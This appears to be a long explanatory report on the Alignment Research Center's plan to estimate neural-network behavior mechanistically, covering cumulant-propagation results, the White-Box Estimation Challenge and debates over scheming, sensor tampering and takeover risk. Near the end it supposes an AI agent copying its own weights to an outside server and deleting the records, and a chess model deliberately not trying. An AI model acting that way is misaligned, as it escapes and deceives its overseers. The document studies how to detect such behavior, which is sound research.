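The factorized algorithm is guaranteed to save a factor of n, and it saves a factor of n² when ε² is exactly 1/nᴷ. If ε² is slightly smaller, the algorithm has to track cumulants of the next order, which takes n times as much computation. Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows, and both assume that the nonlinear function is a polynomial. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to it with more work.

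Their experiments did use ReLU. At width 256, the factorized algorithms were around 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times better for networks with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. The factorized algorithms' advantage with four hidden layers held over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

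These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often run slower than sampling in practice, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware. The slower running time matters little for the scientific question.

### Rare events and training

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, which makes the average output a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It was more accurate than every method they compared it with until the probabilities were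 nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

This is a much better result than the one for QLD, the activation extrapolation method that importance sampling beat in Wu and Hilton's experiments. ARC's safety plan needs this kind of advantage, since a method that only matched sampling would be useless for rare catastrophes. But an unusually high value in a wide random network is a rare event whose probability is easy to estimate, because the neuron's input nearly follows a bell curve and a few cumulants correct most of the difference. Nothing suggests that a trained model's decision to deceive people would depend on its activations in such a simple way.

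The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can use them in place of a loss measured on samples. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers, without running either network on any inputs. This method, called mechanistic distillation, worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate as the student stops being random.

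### The problem of depth

The algorithms compute each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's approximate ones, so errors build up. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. A network twice as deep would then have to be twice as wide for the same accuracy. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the allowed error keeps shrinking.

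In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms. Each entry is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron, by sampling or any other method. The computing budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a set minimum share if the entry uses less.

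| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the organizers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. If the conjecture about depth is right, this change reduces the error of third-order cumulant propagation, relative to the output's variance, by a factor of 512 (8³). When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks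 to decide the prizes. Phase 2 accepts entries until October 17, 2026.

### What contestants report

The contestants' write-ups have more detail, but their figures are largely unchecked, and language models wrote much of the code and some of the text. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant compiled with a language model's help, covers many of these write-ups. According to this survey, two extremely good scores that no published technique could explain were at the top of the public ranking until the organizers removed them.

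Several of the strongest documented entries in Phase 1 used a fixed set of inputs instead of random ones. Multiplying the input of these networks by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so only the input's direction needs sampling. A construction from coding theory provides 66,048 directions that cover the sphere very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the organizers' Monte Carlo reference on the 50 public networks. The set doesn't need to be random, so the method passes ARC's rough test for a mechanistic estimate, which is to avoid random sampling. But the method still assumes that the network behaves similarly on untested inputs, which Winer's stricter rule forbids.

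Other entries combined the approaches. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes a hybrid that runs samples through the first 31 layers and uses mainly analytic formulas for the last.

The best new mechanistic estimator in the survey came from Team Puffi. It tracks third-order cumulants and approximates the fourth-order ones from a few patterns in the covariances. On 30 test networks with 32 layers, it reportedly had about half the error of full fourth-order propagation with about 1/200th of the computation. Its error was still 7.94 times that of sampling with the evenly spread directions. Team Puffi also found that the error grew with depth to the power of 2.69 for third-order propagation and 4.13 for fourth-order. If these measurements are right, they roughly agree with the conjectured powers of 3 and 4. They may also explain why tracking more cumulants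 doesn't fix the method in a deep, narrow network.

A comparison by jamesrahenry found that the two approaches perform almost equally at width 256 and 32 layers. Analytic methods stop outperforming sampling at about 24 layers for width 64, but only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. This near-equal result may differ from the 7.94 figure because the comparisons used different sampling methods as the standard, and the evenly spread directions work much better than ordinary random ones.

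Early reports from Phase 2 favor cumulants, as we would expect from the change of dimensions. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a third-order estimator that ranked around tenth in September 2026 and reportedly scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. The version of third-order propagation in Wu and colleagues' paper would have needed 3.7 times the allowed computation, while 504aldo's estimator used about a quarter of the limit. One of its largest gains in accuracy came from estimating part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with a different multiplier for each layer. 504aldo found the multipliers by fitting them to eight networks and doesn't know why the rule works. Because 504aldo observed the rule rather than deducing it, the estimator isn't purely mechanistic in ARC's sense.

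The same entrant tried to save computation by ignoring departures from a bell curve that arose more than four layers earlier. This made the error almost 50 times as large, which indicates that even early departures affect the final output.

The contest so far supports a narrower claim than ARC's. Mechanistic estimates can be far better than sampling when a random network is wide compared with its depth, and contestants have greatly reduced the compute they need. For deep, narrow networks the evidence favors sampling, and moving Phase 2 to other dimensions doesn't change that result. ARC's prediction concerns the best possible algorithms, so entries found in a few weeks can't refute it. The result does count against expecting a mechanistic method to be easy to find once many people were looking. ARC can still reward the approach it prefers, because it doesn't award all the prizes on score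 alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding, and say that heavy use of sampling or fine-tuned constants makes a method less interesting.

### Networks with some training

Low-order cumulants are enough to estimate the outputs of a wide random network because the many small higher-order effects mostly cancel. Training can select weights that make these effects add up instead. The Alignment Research Center studied this in a simple case, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the output weights v. The center wants an estimator that, given an explanation π, is competitive with sampling for every possible v. It also wants an algorithm that produces π by following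 the training process.

ARC now treats the value entering the final nonlinear function as a polynomial in the network's inputs and computes the cumulants from the polynomial's Hermite coefficients. It does this instead of propagating cumulants through the hidden layer because the important ones may now be of high order. For example, if the polynomial is 3 + 2x₁ + (x₂² − 1), its average is the constant term, 3. Its variance is 6, with 4 from the x₁ term and 2 from the squared term. Its third cumulant is 8, all from the squared term. With many inputs and high degrees, each cumulant becomes an enormous sum over the ways of combining the coefficients.

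The explanation π supplies the coefficients. It can hold all the necessary ones if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside v. The remaining problem in 2025 was computing the sums. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, but otherwise the estimator has to identify and skip negligible terms. ARC expected a full solution to be complex and thought it might be slower than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer, with the weights into that layer left random.

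ARC has also studied networks that are fully trained but tiny. The models in its AlgZoo collection, which AIcrowd recommends to contestants as further reading, have fewer than 1,500 parameters each. A Phase 2 network has more than 10,000 times as many parameters, but they are all random, so the network contains no learned algorithm to explain. The AlgZoo models contain learned algorithms, and the collection's title describes the models as "uninterpreted".

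## Can explanations of large trained networks be found?

ARC can't yet explain even the AlgZoo models to its own standard, as Christiano acknowledges in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. Its plan requires explanations of models with trillions of parameters, at a cost that developers would accept. This is possible only if an explanation exists, is short, and can be found with about as much compute as it took to train the network.

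A short explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits fails the Fermat test, and we want to know why it isn't prime. If it is the product of two huge primes, those primes are a short explanation, and anyone can check them by multiplying. But no known method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Someone who had watched a program multiply the primes to produce the number would already have the explanation.

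Christiano thinks explanations of large networks very likely exist, because he sees these networks as more complex than the systems people have already explained but not different in kind. Matolcsi is less sure that the explanations are always short. He and his colleagues at ARC looked at many famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed little more complex than the statement. The main exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but the group found no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for a plan to align AI.

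Christiano gives the claim about how much effort explanations take less than a 50% chance. He doesn't expect explaining a phenomenon to be much harder than finding it, and points out that mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. But explaining them often took far longer than noticing them, so this record is better evidence that explanations can be found than that they can be found with little effort. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

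### Gliders in a learned model

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), by Christiano, gives a simple example of what a search should find. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update at every step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rules and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects a live cell 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists suspect that an object travels from A to B. They train a model to reproduce the readings, and it happens to do so by randomly filling a grid, with 10% of the cells alive, and then simulating 1,000 steps.

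The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. It predicts that the share of live cells falls to 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and that the sensors are unrelated. A better argument adds three observations:

- The five cells of a glider appear by chance at about 0.004% of starting positions.
- The path ahead of the glider is probably clear.
- A glider that passes through A reaches B 100 steps later.

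The predicted rate is then about 0.004%, which is 40 times the estimate that assumes independence but still less than half the true rate. Some of the shortfall comes from ignoring gliders that form after the first step.

When the pattern occurs again, a program can check whether a glider's five cells appeared and whether its path stayed clear, without needing a human concept of a glider. This check is easy because the explanation is a list of events, but ARC was only tentatively optimistic that something similar would work for heuristic arguments in general. The example also doesn't show how a search would find an explanation, because a person wrote this one.

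### Searching alongside training

Given a formal definition of explanation and a program to check candidates, finding an explanation is a well-defined search problem. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), also by Christiano, begins with the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why it associates "happy" with "smile" would have at most 175 billion. That could be too long for anyone to read, but trying every explanation of that size would take no longer than trying every model of that size.

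Real training improves a model gradually, so the argument has to work step by step. Christiano considered a local search, which tries small random changes to the weights until one lowers the loss. If we have a good explanation of the old weights, explaining the new ones requires only a change to the explanation that is no larger than the change to the weights. He thought an argument for local search could plausibly extend to gradient descent.

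The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle has the same aim. The procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. Start with random weights, for which the estimator needs no explanation.
2. Let training change the weights slightly.
3. Use a record of that change to update the explanation π, so that it accounts for any new structure.
4. Repeat until training ends.

The Alignment Research Center expects that an explaining algorithm could work within the same time or memory limit as training, whatever that limit is. Its closest attempt at such an algorithm is for the network with one wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained.

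The game of life is a counterexample to the idea that explanations are always smaller than models. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but a regularity might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano responded that such a pattern matters only if it arises often enough in the simulation. A search that tries random arrangements with as much computation as the model uses to simulate them should find the pattern about as quickly as it arises in the simulation. He therefore proposed limiting the computation used in the search instead of the length of the explanation. Finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model and running it. In 2022 he had neither a strong argument for this claim nor a clear counterexample.

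ARC also argued that if finding explanations is infeasible, there may also be no efficient way to tell good plans from those that tamper with sensors. Christiano suspected that an argument that telling them apart is feasible would probably suggest that finding explanations is too. This is only an intuition, and a program might be able to separate the two kinds of plan without being able to explain either.

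He also anticipated the complaint that ARC was just moving all the difficulty of alignment into the words "finding explanations". He answered that a precise search problem would be progress even if nobody could solve it, since people working on alignment often struggle to define what they want. ARC still lacks the formal definition that would make the problem precise, so it hasn't yet made this progress.

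### Why ARC wants to watch training

ARC thinks an explanation may have to come from the training process because someone could, in principle, obfuscate the finished weights. An algorithm that records each structure as it forms during training might avoid this problem, since it wouldn't have to recover the structure from the weights later. Similarly, someone who sees two numbers being multiplied doesn't have to factor the product to find them.

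Winer wants the explanation to incorporate every fact the model learns. The model might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, or that a certain Go position calls for a certain kind of move. If the model later made a harmful plan using a scientific fact unknown to people, the estimated chance of catastrophe would take that fact into account. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model known to be honest, and Winer considers that description very loosely correct.

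A complete record of training determines the finished weights, so in that sense no information is missing. But it is difficult to turn the record into something an estimator can use. Each step of gradient descent may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and a new structure may be hard to recognize as it forms.

Matolcsi raised two practical difficulties. First, most training begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The explanation would have to start by accounting for the model's low loss on this task, and be general enough to turn into an explanation of any later behavior, such as keeping a diamond on camera. He accepted that this was possible in theory but found it daunting. Second, a company might continue training a model it made years earlier, when nobody was building an explanation. He believed ARC's position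 was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Behavior that depends on the world

In 2025, Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from data, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". An explanation has to assume some of these facts, but it would be useless for detecting deception if it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. He knew of no satisfactory way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

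Replying to him in 2026, Christiano called ARC's new answers bolder and more falsifiable. In 2025 ARC expected to treat even some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as unexplained regularities. If an explanation could assume that, it was unclear why it couldn't also assume that a model tells the truth. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, given a chess model and its opponent, an estimator should predict how much losing a queen lowers the model's chance of winning, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a set of games.

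ARC would still learn facts about outside data, but it would prefer the simplest ones that account for the network's performance. One simple fact is the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which corresponds to a tiny part of the model's parameters. Christiano argues that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would not adopt it in a search for simple facts. The estimator would have to derive the good behavior from simpler facts about the data and from the network's calculations.

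This is a better answer than an arbitrary list of permitted assumptions. But whether a fact is simple depends on the language used to express it. In English, "the model behaves well" is shorter than statements of many facts about politics. ARC's answer requires a formal language in which that sentence has to include a description of the model, and ARC has not yet specified such a language.

Tool use raises a related problem, because a model may succeed at a task by using a Python interpreter, searching the web or asking people for help, and its weights can't contain everything about those outside systems. ARC answered in 2025 that an explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with explaining the model's actual success, because an account based only on the model's beliefs would explain why it *expects* to succeed. Christiano replies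 that the explanation should include facts about the environment itself, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right result. A learned component would represent these facts, and training would reward it for accurate predictions.

Some of those outside systems have goals of their own. We can explain the food on a store's shelves by saying that competent employees are responsible for stocking it, even if we don't know how they do it. Matolcsi expects explanations of complicated plans to need similar appeals to an agent's goals and competence. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera footage whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same ambiguity arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work.

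Christiano agrees that an AI would be uncertain whether a new AI it built was aligned. He says ARC's plan offers methods for aligning systems of the current kind, which automated researchers could also use, but does not guarantee that every later system will be aligned. He limits what ARC promises, but does not say here how an explanation should treat people the AI hires.

### Dividing the effort

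Some answers inside a network are not worth the effort of finding. In Matolcsi's example, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. If a search for explanations scores higher for finding common causes, it may spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. There could be countless facts like this, including facts about the model's own workings, and the search might use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception.

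ARC had considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search toward the parts of a model that affect safety. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's output back to those parts. He thought that deciding how to divide effort across the model was crucial for explaining anything interesting, and he saw no way to do it.

In his 2026 reply, Christiano says ARC no longer seems to need such a division when explaining the model. The estimator now has a computing budget, m, so its estimate of a quantity X is Gₘ(X | π). The explanation π covers the structure that training put into the model, whatever questions people later ask. For a model with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion. π would leave out the endless unstructured details of the model's behavior, and the estimator would work out more of them as m increased. A question that takes n bits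 to specify might need another n bits of advice.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how this might work for a chess model that sometimes decides not to play well. He says the system's estimate of the model's chance of winning should fall in those games, because the explanation has to include the mechanisms by which trying leads to victory. The system would never report that the model isn't trying. A chess program written by hand would need a partly handwritten explanation, which he conjectures would not be much harder to produce than the program.

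ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, since gradient descent learns by reducing that loss. He expects these to include everything the model could have learned about its environment, but says this part of the plan has received less attention.

### What guides the search

Any search also needs a prior, a preference for some explanations over others before it considers the evidence. An earlier reply to Matolcsi compared this to training. Gradient descent memorizes the name "Barack Obama" but stores a general rule about falling fruit, and it finds a workable balance between the two by reducing the loss, without explicit instructions. The hope is that a search for explanations could follow training closely enough to take a fact as given only when the model does. The search would then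 have to explain deliberate deception, because the model does not take it as given.

Matolcsi was not convinced. He found it unsurprising that a preference for simplicity, combined with data, produces a useful model, but noted that this preference doesn't necessarily prevent scheming. Finding an adequate explanation is harder, because it must account for scheming even if doing so neither helps explain the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler, yet it must leave out other irrelevant details. He couldn't see what prior would achieve this.

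The 2026 plan partly avoids the objection by aiming to capture all the structure that training adds, including any that produces scheming, so the search doesn't have to single out scheming as important. But the search has to be nearly complete, and Christiano concedes that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer familiar enough with the work to respond constructively.

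### Learning the input distribution

Explaining networks in purely formal settings would not be enough for ARC's purposes. One of its researchers had hoped to postpone the question of real data, but after talking with Matolcsi and others agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to address it. Any model that might pose a serious risk will have learned from data about the world.

ARC proposes to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, then analyze the model mechanistically on that distribution. In Winer's simplest example, each input is a single number x from a bell curve with known variance and unknown mean. We have T samples and want the average of f(x), where f is the model. Ordinary sampling runs the model on all T numbers and averages the outputs. The alternative uses the T numbers only to estimate the mean of the bell curve, then calculates the average of f over the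 whole curve. Both methods have an expected squared error proportional to 1/T, but the second method's error is smaller.

For example, suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and f(x) is 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is 0.135%. With 1,000 samples, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average the model's 1,000 outputs | 0.116 |
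| Estimate the mean, then calculate | 0.014 |

The squared error of the second method is about 70 times smaller, but only if the inputs follow a bell curve. If one input in 100 is always exactly 5, the correct answer rises to 1.13%. The second method still gives about 0.16%, however many samples it uses, whereas averaging the outputs would eventually reveal the mistake.

For realistic inputs, Winer suggests a much more flexible family of distributions, such as those a randomly initialized image generator could produce. Fitting one would require a large learned model, which would then need an explanation. He says that over a few months this area has gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions that ARC has yet to take up.

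### Programs with a time limit

Searching for an explanation also requires deciding what form it should take. ARC's best guess is a compressed description of the network, based on sophistication, which measures only the structure in a string of data. Describing the distribution that the trained weights are typical of could turn the problem of explaining one peculiar network into estimating the behavior of a typical one, the kind of network ARC's existing methods are designed for.

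Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor sophistication can be computed in general, because both allow programs to run for any length of time. ARC therefore considers versions with a time limit. For a limit t, the bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within t steps. Lowering the limit can make the shortest program longer. For instance, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has a short description if the limit is long enough to run the generator, but may look completely random under a shorter limit.

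For AlphaZero, the proposed series of longer and faster programs would start with a short program that repeats the whole training run and end with one that contains the finished weights and outputs them immediately. A saved copy of the half-trained network would usually not work as an intermediate program, because it is as long as the finished network and still needs more training. The intermediate programs would have to describe what training had learned in fewer bits than the weights.

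Winer sees a possible link between this idea and watching a network train, since both describe the network through a process that could create it. The step-by-step record of training might supply the series of programs, but he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection or any non-trivial example of the problem.

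## How ARC's plan changed, and the dispute over it as a strategy

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out to elicit latent knowledge from models. It now describes its work as outperforming random sampling at understanding neural network outputs. ARC still presents this as part of the agenda in its report from that year, but its immediate goal has changed several times.

| Period | Main goal | Place of latent knowledge in the plan |
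|---|---|---|
| 2021 to early 2022 | Train a reporter that answers honestly | The central problem |
| Late 2022 | Explain a model's behavior and detect inputs that the explanation doesn't cover | The main use for explanations |
| 2024 | Use explanations to detect abnormal mechanisms and to estimate the chance of rare failures | One of two central problems |
| 2025 | Estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does | A possible later use for the estimates |
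| 2026 | Estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to lower it | Left mostly to an optional step |

ARC moved away from training reporters because its strategies kept failing in the worst case, while there was no clear counterexample to looking for the normal reason behind a prediction.

In 2024 Hilton gave a broader account of ARC's research, showing how projects it had published separately fit together. The overall aim was to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. This required getting models to reveal what they know and keeping them aligned on inputs unlike those in training. Explanations were meant to help with both, so their proposed uses included estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe, which doesn't depend on latent knowledge. ARC was also narrowing its theoretical work. According to Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025,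 ARC set aside the search for a formal language that could express every heuristic argument in mathematics, though it still hoped to find one eventually, and concentrated on what seemed more immediately useful for neural networks.

The matching sampling principle gave researchers a figure to beat. Winer writes in ARC's 2026 overview that the principle produced many concrete technical problems, and that progress on them clarified the larger plan. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit by a physicist who had found the problem of latent knowledge sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments. The daily work at ARC was "astonishingly concrete" and consisted largely of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. Concreteness is a good reason to change research problems, but it doesn't show that solving the new problem will help with the problem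 of latent knowledge.

### The 2026 pipeline

Winer's overview, which he wrote from his own point of view, describes the plan as of June 2026.

1. Watch a model train and detect each structure that training adds to its weights.
2. Turn these structures into an explanation that improves a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
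4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

A catastrophe could be a coup by the model itself, or sabotage that leads a later model to carry one out.

The plan needs several ingredients, and Winer is frank about how far along each one is.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | Working algorithms for some random networks |
| Tools that turn structure into explanations | Half-formed ideas, with no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
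| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little work, but the open questions are now more definite |
| A standard of good behavior to train toward | The most neglected part |
| MAD (optional) | Mostly on hold, with no precise conjecture |

MAD is on hold because ARC wants to find explanations before deciding how to use them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that explanations should eventually let developers define a loss in terms of what causes their observations. He adds that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

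### What happened to latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is no longer ARC's immediate goal. The pipeline estimates a probability rather than getting the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The model's knowledge would still affect the estimate through the explanation, but nobody would learn what the model knew.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how this might work during a takeover attempt. The estimator's operators would ask it how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated the incident. As in his chess example, the estimator would have no concept of "trying", so it would never report that a model was trying to take over.

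Suppose an AI agent that normally repairs software starts copying its own weights to an outside server and deleting the records. An investigation would probably find something alarming, so a good estimate of that probability should jump as soon as the agent begins. People already know how to ask whether an investigation would find something alarming, and in principle they could find out by investigating everything the agent does, but this would take far too long. The estimator would give them a quick answer.

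The estimate would not rise if the takeover looked harmless even to investigators. Christiano suggests asking about a more drastic investigation, in which people shut down every AI system at the most damning moment and then examine what happened. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He says ARC will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves.

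This is the tampered-sensor problem again. If a robber can fake the evidence that any later inspection would find, a question about inspections gets the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen. MAD or a substitute is therefore optional only for catastrophes that an investigation would reveal.

Christiano plans to address this problem last. ARC is starting with purely computational behavior, which it can define exactly, and plans to move on to events that people can observe. It would try to refer to hidden facts only after that, for example by defining the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. Christiano has some thoughts about why this should work but says they are far from complete.

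### Christiano's return and his odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026, and Hilton remained vice president of research. Christiano planned to focus mainly on ARC's agenda for six months while still advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

He thinks one of the plan's two bets, that good explanations always exist, is very likely right, but he gives less than even odds to the other, that finding them takes little more effort than training did. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend its methods to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about those models that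 sampling can't answer.

As a rough illustration, if "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 40%, there is a 36% chance that both bets succeed. A 10% chance overall then implies a little more than a one-in-four chance that everything else succeeds, including the work on real-world data and finishing in time.

Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional opportunity, arguing that if every project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at approximately zero, which is why he left.

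The disagreement may not last long. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by early to mid-2027, though he does not promise success by then.

Since August 2026, the main news has been about Christiano's other work. On September 9, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He was still head of ARC in mid-November, when Patel (2026) interviewed him in *Paul Christiano*. No verdict on ARC's bets had appeared by then.

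### A backup if other methods fail together

Christiano's main argument for ARC is that it provides a backup in case existing alignment methods fail. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He worries that these methods would fail together. Many researchers adjust the training process in the hope that models will generalize well, but all of this work could fail if sufficiently capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set it up. Others monitor models for malicious behavior, but monitoring stops working when people can't recognize such behavior even after someone points it out. Better tests might still reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers may have no good way to respond.

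ARC wants a loss that, unlike an ordinary one, also depends on what a model would do in situations developers can't reproduce. If this worked, the loss would penalize a model that behaves well in training only to avoid a penalty, without relying on luck in how training generalizes.

If existing methods fail, Christiano expects other safety work to provide months or years of extra time, but probably not decades. People would be busy with immediate threats then, so he thinks they should do some of the thinking now. He also sees little need to wait for more advanced systems to show how current methods fail. He thinks his 2016 prediction of what powerful AI would look like describes the systems of 2026 well.

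This is a good argument for having some backup. Whether ARC's plan is the right one depends on how likely it is to work and what else its researchers could do.

### A long chain of unfinished steps

Matolcsi's broadest objection is that the plan needs too many things that don't exist yet. He compared the work at ARC to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The mathematical and empirical researchers were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while the conceptual researchers were planning the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody knew how to write. He believed many of the steps were extremely hard and suspected some were impossible. His colleagues thought that progress was faster than he believed and that the gap between the two ends was smaller.

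Hilton answered that the work could be valuable even if ARC didn't complete its whole plan. He thought the best case for ARC's work was an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network from mechanistic interpretability would be. On this view, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and estimating the probability of rare catastrophes are test cases for the theory, and ARC can revise its plans for them.

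Matolcsi agreed that such a theory would be exciting, but asked for an application that didn't depend on explaining facts learned from real data. Hilton and others came up with only one, which was using an estimator to calculate the chance of a catastrophe when both the catastrophe and the distribution of inputs are formally defined. Hilton didn't find this especially compelling. A partial theory could therefore be a scientific success long before it made any real model safer. Hilton concluded that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

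### Worst-case theory and real models

Vaintrob thinks ARC has too little contact with real networks. He objects to its preference for mathematics over stories and to its reason for planning for the worst case. Theorists often avoid assumptions about current networks because later training might make those assumptions false, and because developers who restricted themselves to networks that satisfied such an assumption might lose out to competitors who didn't.

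Vaintrob argues that this worry applies mainly to assumptions that must hold exactly, such as that some quantity is zero. Many useful assumptions in physics remain true when a system changes slightly, and only a large, noticeable change can break them. A theory that starts from real networks and allows for moderate changes could therefore be robust without covering every possible network. He also expects the mathematics to be more elegant. He would like researchers who study real models and theorists at places like ARC to exchange ideas more often.

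Hilton largely accepted the advice about testing ideas on examples, and said ARC should look for concrete cases that could quickly show whether its intuitions were wrong. But he defended working on the worst case. He considers empirical approaches more promising overall, though he thinks they could fail together if they all depend on the same facts about current systems. Empirical approaches also receive far more effort, so he sees more value in a few people trying something different.

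Each of them makes a valid point. ARC has since tested its ideas more often, but mostly on random networks, which lack the regularities that Vaintrob expects a good theory to use. Christiano says explaining even the tiny trained models in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

### Whether there is enough time

Christiano's forecasts suggest that ARC could run out of time. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If it arrived that soon, ARC might have had time only to learn that its approach doesn't work. The plan is much more likely to matter if progress is slower, if developers pause, or if AI systems do a large share of the remaining research.

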